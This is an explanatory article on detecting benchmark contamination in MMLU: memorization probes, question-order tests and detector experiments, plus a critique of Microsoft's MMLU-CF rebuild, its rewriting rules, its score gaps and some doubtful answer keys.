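All three models guessed the hidden option much less often on the new questions, which suggests that they remember some of the old ones. But they also guessed some hidden options exactly on the new questions, which they could not have trained on. Islam and colleagues suspect that patterns in the options made these guesses possible. So *b* is above zero, at least for questions like these. The comparison doesn't give a value of *b* for MMLU, because the new questions differ from the old ones in difficulty and style as well as in age. Gemini and Claude had also written and checked the new questions, which may have made the hidden options easier for those two models to guess.

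Reddy and Karmakar tested six models with TS-Guessing in their March 2026 audit, using the same MMLU questions as in their web search. The six models' exact match rates are far lower than those for GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

| Study | Model | Exact match rate, hidden MMLU distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-4 | 57% |
| Deng and colleagues | ChatGPT | 52% |
| Deng and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 1% |
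| Deng and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | 0% |
| Reddy and Karmakar | Qwen3 235B | 21.4% |
| Reddy and Karmakar | DeepSeek-V3 | 19.9% |
| Reddy and Karmakar | GPT-4o | 15.6% |
| Reddy and Karmakar | GPT-4o mini | 15.0% |
| Reddy and Karmakar | Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% |
| Reddy and Karmakar | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% |

GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4, yet its rate is about a quarter as high. Reddy and Karmakar ran the probe on all their sampled questions, including those Deng and colleagues would have removed as too easy to guess, which should have raised the rate. The prompts may account for some of the difference. Whatever the reason, the 57% figure is not a reliable estimate of how much later models remember.

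Reddy and Karmakar still report signs of memorization for 72.5% of the questions, because they also counted much looser matches. A question counts if the model's guess shares at least half its words with the hidden distractor. For the hyoid question, a guess of "the third pharyngeal arch" when the hidden option was "the second pharyngeal arch" would match three of the four words, so the question would count as memorized. A question also counts if the model can fill in the question's longest word after the researchers blank it out. In the hyoid question that word is "embryological", which a model that knows anatomy might well guess from the rest of the sentence.

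The researchers compare their results with chance rates of about 5% for the hidden option and 0.002% for the blanked word. They assumed these rates instead of measuring them on new questions, and they set the rate for the blanked word as if the model picked words at random from the dictionary. The 72.5% figure is therefore weak evidence that the model remembers MMLU questions.

DeepSeek-R1's results seem to come from a technical fault. R1 never reproduced a hidden option or a blanked word exactly, but it had the highest rate of partial matches, 76.6%. Reddy and Karmakar call this "distributed memorization". But in the same audit, R1 got only 29.2% of ordinary MMLU questions right, barely better than guessing, while DeepSeek-V3 got 67.7% right. R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers, so the audit's software probably failed to find the answer in the text. If the software compared the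 whole text with the hidden option, that would also explain the many partial matches.

The audit also tested whether models depend on the original wording. When GPT-4o reworded 100 MMLU questions, the average accuracy of the six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4%. It fell to 54.5% when GPT-4o replaced key names with indirect descriptions. The lower scores could be a sign of memorization, but replacing "the hyoid" with "the U-shaped bone in the neck" also adds a step that makes a question harder for anyone. The results are also inconsistent, because the average fall for the indirect version is 11.5 points in the breakdown by subject but 7.0 in the breakdown by model. The audit's inflation estimate of 4.0 points isn't based on any of these tests.

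### Looking for the original question order

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, developed a test with a built-in control. A benchmark file lists its questions in a particular order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that never saw the file has no reason to find it more probable than any other order, while a model that trained on the file might. The researchers divide the file into blocks of consecutive questions and calculate for each block

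*s* = log *p*(published order) − average log *p*(shuffled orders).

For a clean model, *s* should average zero, so a standard statistical test can show whether the average is too high to be due to chance. Skill at guessing can't cause a false positive, because the shuffled versions contain the same questions.

Oren and colleagues checked the method by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on data that included ten test sets. The method detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times, including three MMLU subjects, but none of the three that appeared once.

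The method was harder to apply to real models because the order of MMLU's questions is not always arbitrary. For 14 of the 57 subjects, it flagged GPT-2 or BioMedLM, two models that could not have trained on MMLU. Oren and colleagues excluded those subjects and combined results for the other 43. The p-value, the probability that a clean model would show such a strong preference by chance, was 0.014 for Llama 2 7B, 0.011 for Mistral 7B and 0.362 for Pythia 1.4B.

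Oren and colleagues treat the two low values as suggestive, not as proof, because they had to choose which subjects to leave out. The result for Llama 2 fits Meta's finding of contamination. Mistral 7B scored only 1% on TS-Guessing, which is another reason not to take a low TS-Guessing score as evidence that a model is uncontaminated. But a p-value doesn't show how many questions a model remembers. Oren and colleagues' test would also miss questions that leaked through practice exams or study sites, which don't follow the order of the MMLU files.

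### Trying the detectors on known leaks

*Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) measured how well three methods find leaked MMLU questions. The researchers chose 600 questions that a model had answered wrongly and whose text it predicted poorly, then trained the model on 300 of them for ten passes. They repeated this with four models of up to 8 billion parameters. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of flagged questions that had leaked with the share of leaked questions that the method flagged. Since half the questions had leaked, a method that flagged everything would score 66.7%.

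- Asking the model to regenerate the answer options scored 82% to 88%.
- Checking whether the model finds the published order of the four options more probable than any other order scored 79% to 85%.
- Checking whether the model can still answer after seeing only the last seven words of the question scored 51% to 69%. For three of the four models, this was worse than flagging everything.

Two of the methods can therefore find a heavy, recent leak. Hidayat and colleagues then had models regenerate the options for all of MMLU, and flagged 35% of the questions for DeepSeek and even more for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. These figures probably include many lucky guesses, because regenerating one of the four options was enough for a flag. The experiment's clean questions were ones the models found unfamiliar, so it probably understates how often the method flags an easy question that never leaked.

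Samuel and colleagues tested a form of leakage closer to how developers fine-tune models. They trained Llama 2 70B for three passes on the entire MMLU test set, with each answer replaced by a worked explanation. This training barely changed the detectors' results.

| Detector | Result on MMLU before the leak | After the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Guided instruction: exact or near-exact matches in ten questions | 0 | 0 |
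| Quiz with reworded copies: share of originals picked (guessing gives 25%) | 29% | 33% |
| Quiz on which question comes next in the dataset: share correct (guessing gives about 25%) | 26% | 24% |
| Question-order test: p-value | 0.99 | 0.81 |

They also tried Min-K%, the method based on word probabilities. Its value for MMLU changed noticeably, but it changed nearly as much for test sets that the researchers had left out of training, so they could not use it to tell which sets had leaked. The methods also gave inconsistent results. Across all the models and datasets in the study, the highest rank correlation between any two methods was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement.

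Three passes may have left the model with little memory of the questions. In that case, the detectors were right about its memory, but it would have been wrong to conclude that MMLU was absent from the training data. Fu and colleagues found a similar problem with ordinary pre-training data. They tested three assumptions behind common detection methods on text the models had trained on, and the methods often did no better than random guessing. They suggest that models may learn the general patterns of their training text instead of memorizing individual passages. If so, even a well-designed memory test will miss many of the MMLU questions that a model has trained on.

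## MMLU-CF, a rebuilt benchmark with a closed test set

Searches and memory tests can't reliably show which models have seen MMLU's questions, but researchers can replace the benchmark. Two well-known revisions of MMLU address problems other than contamination. MMLU-Pro puts more weight on reasoning, but *Infini-gram mini* (2025) still flagged 16.2% of its questions in DCLM-baseline, a public training corpus, compared with 27.7% of MMLU's. MMLU-Redux corrects the answer keys of a 3,000-question sample, and Codesota's *MMLU-Redux* page puts the share of faulty questions in MMLU at about 6.5%.

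Microsoft built MMLU-CF (the "CF" stands for "contamination-free") to address the leaking of test questions into training data. The company collected new questions from the web, rewrote them so that a memorized answer would be less useful, and kept half of them private.

### How Microsoft built it

| Step | What Microsoft did | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Extracted multiple-choice questions with answers from over 200 billion web documents | 2.7 million |
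| Cleaning | Removed duplicates, questions not in English, and questions with missing options or answers | 1.66 million |
| Sampling | Selected questions by difficulty, subject and website | 50,000 |
| Checking | Kept questions that three AI models rated highly | 20,000 |
| Rewriting | Applied three rules, then split the questions in two | 10,000 closed and 10,000 public |

Microsoft had GPT-4o rate the difficulty of MMLU's questions from 0 to 9, and nearly a third were rated below level 4. In the first version of the paper *MMLU-CF*, Microsoft gives these easy questions as one reason for high MMLU scores. It had GPT-4o rate the new questions on the same scale and sampled them around level 6. MMLU-CF should therefore be harder than MMLU even for a model that has seen neither benchmark.

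In the checking step, GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude scored each question from 1 to 5. The criteria included whether the question was clear and factually correct, and whether its options overlapped. Microsoft kept questions with an average score above 4.

The paper's example shows how the three rewriting rules work. The original question is "What is the rule h\*x = x\*h called?" The options are (A) commutativity, (B) associativity, (C) distributive and (D) transitive, and the answer is A.

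1. GPT-4o rewords the question: "What is the term for the rule h\*x = x\*h?"
2. A shuffle changes the order of the options. Commutativity moves from A to C, so a model that remembers only the letter A now gets the question wrong.
3. In half of the questions, "None of the other choices" replaces one option at random. Here it replaces associativity, a distractor, so the answer is still C. If it had replaced commutativity, "None of the other choices" would have become the correct answer.

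With four options and a 50% chance of a replacement, the third rule should remove the correct answer from about one question in eight.

### The gap between public and closed scores

Microsoft published the validation set so that outsiders could inspect the questions and run their own evaluations. To get a score on the closed test set, developers give Microsoft a model, or access to one, and Microsoft runs the test.

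The two halves also make it possible to detect later leaks. Both come from the same pool of questions, so a model that has trained on neither should score about the same on each. If a later model trains on the published questions, only its public score should rise. For example, if a model scored 80% on the public half and 74% on the closed half, its public score would be inflated by roughly 6 points.

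Microsoft measured the first gaps before it released the validation set. GPT-4o scored 73.4% on both halves. About 60% of the gaps were smaller than 0.5 points, and the largest was 1.5. Chance alone would produce gaps of this size. For a model with 70% accuracy, the standard error of the difference between two sets of 10,000 questions is

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000) ≈ 0.65 percentage points,

so a single model would need a gap of about 1.3 points before a leak became a likely explanation.

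The gap can only reveal leaks of the published half. Both halves come from the same original web pages, so a model that trained on those pages could gain equally on each, and the gap would stay near zero. The newest models in the 2025 edition of *MMLU-CF*, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, came out only weeks after the validation set, too early to show whether that set has leaked since. It could easily have leaked, because a copy of *MMLU-CF* on Hugging Face lists each question next to its answer letter.

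### Scores and rankings

Microsoft ranked 50 models, and all of them scored lower on MMLU-CF than on MMLU. The five best models kept their places, although GPT-4o and o3-mini tied on MMLU-CF. Further down, some models moved by as many as seven places.

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-CF, closed test set | Change in points | Rank on MMLU → MMLU-CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 92.3% | 80.3% | −12.0 | 1 → 1 |
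| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.8% | 76.3% | −14.5 | 2 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.5% | 73.9% | −14.6 | 3 → 3 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 73.4% | −14.6 | 4 → 4 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 86.9% | 73.4% | −13.5 | 5 → 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.3% | 68.8% | −17.5 | 7 → 11 |
| Qwen2 72B | 82.3% | 63.7% | −18.6 | 13 → 20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.2% | 63.9% | −11.3 | 25 → 19 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.3% | 53.7% | −17.6 | 29 → 36 |

Contamination may explain some of these changes in rank, as Microsoft suggests, because a model that had memorized more of MMLU would fall further on new questions. But the MMLU scores are not all comparable. Most come from 5-shot tests without written reasoning. The score for Llama 3.1 70B, which fell four places, comes from a zero-shot test in which the model could reason in writing first. The scores for several Qwen2.5 models come from MMLU-Redux. Microsoft pairs the same MMLU-CF score for Qwen2.5 0.5B with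 an MMLU score of 45.1% in one table and 24.1% in another. Mai and Liang (2024) complain in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that developers often produce their MMLU scores in inconsistent ways, and they built a leaderboard with standard prompts for this reason.

Small differences can also move a model several places. On MMLU-CF, the nine models ranked 26th to 34th are within 1.2 points of each other. The prompt may also explain why Gemma 2 9B was one of the two models that fell furthest. Its MMLU-CF score dropped from 53.7% to 32.1% when Microsoft left out the five worked examples, while most models lost no more than a point or two.

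### How much of the drop is contamination?

GPT-4o scored 14.6 points lower on MMLU-CF than on MMLU. It scored 79.8% on the new questions before Microsoft applied the three rules, so 8.2 points of the drop come from the different questions and 6.4 from the rules.

Some of those 8.2 points could come from an inflated MMLU score, but the new questions are also harder by design and cover a different mix of subjects. For example, computer science makes up 13.1% of the closed test set, and GPT-4o got only 55.5% of those questions right. Microsoft also applied the same rules to MMLU itself, which helps separate these effects.

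| Model and questions | No rules | Reworded | Also shuffled | Also option replaced | Total cost of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMLU | 88.0% | 86.1% | 85.0% | 79.8% | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o, new questions | 79.8% | 78.6% | 77.9% | 73.4% | 6.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MMLU | 71.4% | 68.5% | 67.3% | 62.1% | 9.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, new questions | 65.3% | 63.1% | 62.8% | 58.2% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 68.1% | 66.3% | 65.2% | 59.1% | 9.0 |
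| Llama 3.1 8B, new questions | 63.8% | 62.3% | 61.8% | 57.1% | 6.7 |

The rules cost every model more on MMLU than on the new questions. Microsoft attributes the difference to contamination, since a model that relies on memory has more to lose when the wording and options change. Microsoft doesn't turn this into an estimate of inflation, but its figures allow one:

inflation ≈ cost of the rules on MMLU − cost of the rules on the new questions.

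This gives an inflation from contamination of 1.8 points for GPT-4o, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 2.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Contamination would then account for about an eighth of GPT-4o's 14.6-point drop. Another 6.4 points would come from the rules, which make any question harder, and the remaining 6.4 from the new questions being harder than MMLU's.

The calculation depends on three assumptions:

- **The new questions have not leaked.** If they have, some of the 6.4 points that the rules cost GPT-4o on them is also lost memory, and the estimate is too low.
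- **The rules remove the entire benefit of a leak.** If a model that remembers the original can still use that memory on the rewritten version, the estimate is again too low.
- **Without contamination, the rules would cost the same number of points on both sets.** This is doubtful, because GPT-4o gets more MMLU questions right and so has more correct answers to lose. If the rules instead cost a fixed share of correct answers, the estimates fall to 1.1 points for GPT-4o, 1.5 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.8 for Llama 3.1 8B.

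The comparison with new questions is still valuable. Reddy and Karmakar made no such comparison in their test with indirect descriptions, so the 19.8-point drops they found in law and ethics may reflect those subjects' high leak rates, as they suggest, or just harder wording.

In Microsoft's tests, the rules lowered the scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B more than GPT-4o's, on the new questions as well as the original ones. This weakens Microsoft's conclusion that weaker models are more susceptible to contamination, because rewriting may just confuse them more.

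### Does rewriting work?

Other researchers have tested the second assumption most directly. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) leaked five benchmarks, including MMLU, to ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. In the mild version, they mixed the test questions with 20,000 other fine-tuning examples and trained for one pass. In the intensive version, they trained on the test questions alone for three passes. They then checked whether 20 ways of rewriting the questions would cancel the effect of the leak.

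They scored each method on two measures. *Fidelity* is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the rewriting. *Resistance* is the share of rewritten questions on which a model gets the same result before and after training on the originals. A perfect method would score 1 on both. These are some of the results for MMLU:

| Rewriting method | Fidelity | Resistance, mild leak | Resistance, intensive leak |
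|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Changed sentence structure | 0.910 | 0.882 | 0.858 |
| Shuffled options | 0.814 | 0.891 | 0.868 |
| Six edits combined, including added context and an extra distractor | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New AI-written question testing recall of related facts | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.965 |

The intensive leak changed the result on 14.8% of questions without rewriting, 14.1% with synonyms, and 13.2% with shuffled options. Only entirely new questions made a large difference, and those no longer test the same thing. In one example from another benchmark, the combined edits turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer wrong.

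The resistance figures probably make rewriting look somewhat worse than it is, because any fine-tuning changes some of a model's answers, whether or not the model has memorized the test. Sun and colleagues also chose their "clean" models with TS-Guessing and two other detectors that can miss leaks. But these problems affect all the methods, and light edits still did little better than no edits. The first two rules of MMLU-CF are light edits, so a model trained on the original web questions would probably keep much of its advantage.

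None of the 20 methods replaced an option with "None of the other choices". In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) tested a stricter version of this rule, replacing the correct option in every question with "None of the other answers". They used 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 questions from a Spanish university entrance exam that had never been public.

Accuracy fell by an average of 57% on MMLU and 50% on the unpublished exam, relative to the original scores. GPT-4o, for example, went from 84% to 58% on MMLU. Since the models did almost as badly on questions that could not have leaked, most of the fall is not due to contamination. GPT-3.5 Turbo got only 9% of the altered MMLU questions right, far worse than guessing, probably because "none of the above" is usually wrong in real exams and models have learned to avoid it.

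Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret the larger fall on MMLU as a sign of contamination. It could be, but the exams also differ in level and subject. The paper's comparison of languages doesn't support the same conclusion. The translations are less likely to have leaked, but on both exams the average fall was slightly larger in translation than in the original language.

This helps to explain why the third rule lowers scores more than any other rule in MMLU-CF. If it removes the correct answer from one question in eight, and GPT-4o loses 26 points on those questions, its overall score falls by about 3 points. In Microsoft's test on MMLU, the rule lowered GPT-4o's score by 5.2 points.

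### Is it contamination-free?

The 20,000 questions come from public web pages, mostly examination websites, and Microsoft did not search any model's training data for them. A model trained on one of those pages has seen a semantic duplicate of an MMLU-CF question, often with its answer. Microsoft acknowledges that the originals could be in training data and says the rules are meant to reduce the effect. The name "contamination-free" is therefore too strong, but the closed test set prevents developers from downloading the finished questions and training on them, as anyone can with MMLU.

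To support the claim that MMLU-CF is contamination-free, Microsoft tested whether 40 models could recall answer options. It gave them 1,000 sampled questions without the options and asked for a letter from A to D. Some models wrote out options of their own, and Microsoft counted how many matched the real ones. On MMLU, about 90% of the models matched fewer than 1% of the options, and the rest matched between 1% and 5%. On MMLU-CF, every model matched fewer than 0.2%.

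The rates on MMLU are low, but this is a much harder task than TS-Guessing, which shows the model all the options but one. A model can also match the options without having memorized them. Microsoft's main example asks which disease doctors treat with a certain enzyme, and the model correctly listed Fabry, Gaucher, Hurler and Pompe. A model with good medical knowledge might guess these, since they are four well-known enzyme deficiencies in alphabetical order. The near-zero rate on MMLU-CF is also partly a result of the rules, because a model that remembered the original web question perfectly would still fail to match options that Microsoft had shuffled or replaced.

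Companies outside Microsoft have received closed questions. When Microsoft had GPT-4o rate the questions' difficulty, it withheld the options and answers to avoid leaking them to the model's operator. But it included the options when it asked GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude to check the questions. Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the questions to the company that runs it. If a company trained on these prompts, the contamination would be input-only, since the prompts need not contain the answers.

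Because the test set is closed, it also cannot be checked by anyone outside Microsoft. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) object to private test sets for this reason in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*. They propose publishing each question only as the internal numbers that a model computes while reading it. Another model could continue from those numbers to an answer, but developers could not use them for ordinary training, which needs the text. The method would require an accurate way to translate the numbers between models, since a poor translation would lower scores for reasons unrelated to ability. It would also hide the wording of the questions from human reviewers.

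Such reviewers are needed, judging by the 42 public questions that Microsoft printed as samples. At least three have doubtful answer keys:

- One asks for the advantages of electron-beam welding. The options are absence of porosity, clean welds, less distortion and "All of these", and the key is clean welds. The process normally takes place in a vacuum and heats only a narrow zone, which favors all three advantages, so "All of these" looks like the better answer.
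- Another asks what functions a diode can perform, and the key is "demodulator". "Rectifier" is also an option, and it is the best-known use of a diode.
- A third asks for the capital of the Hoysalas, a medieval Indian dynasty. The key is Dwarasamudra, but another option is Halebeedu, the modern name of the same place.

The replacement rule can create further errors, because Microsoft applied it after the three models had checked the questions. For example, the answer to one sample question, "Which of these structures is the smallest?", is a hydrogen atom. If the rule had replaced that option with "None of the other choices", the answer key would have been wrong, because a viroid would have been the smallest structure left.

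Microsoft reports that a manual review of 200 questions raised the questions' accuracy from 86% to 99.5%. If 99.5% is the accuracy of the finished benchmark, about 100 of its 20,000 questions are faulty. If the reviewers corrected only those 200, up to 14% of the rest could be faulty. Wrong answer keys lower the scores of models that know the right answer, so they may account for some of the drop that Microsoft attributes to contamination.
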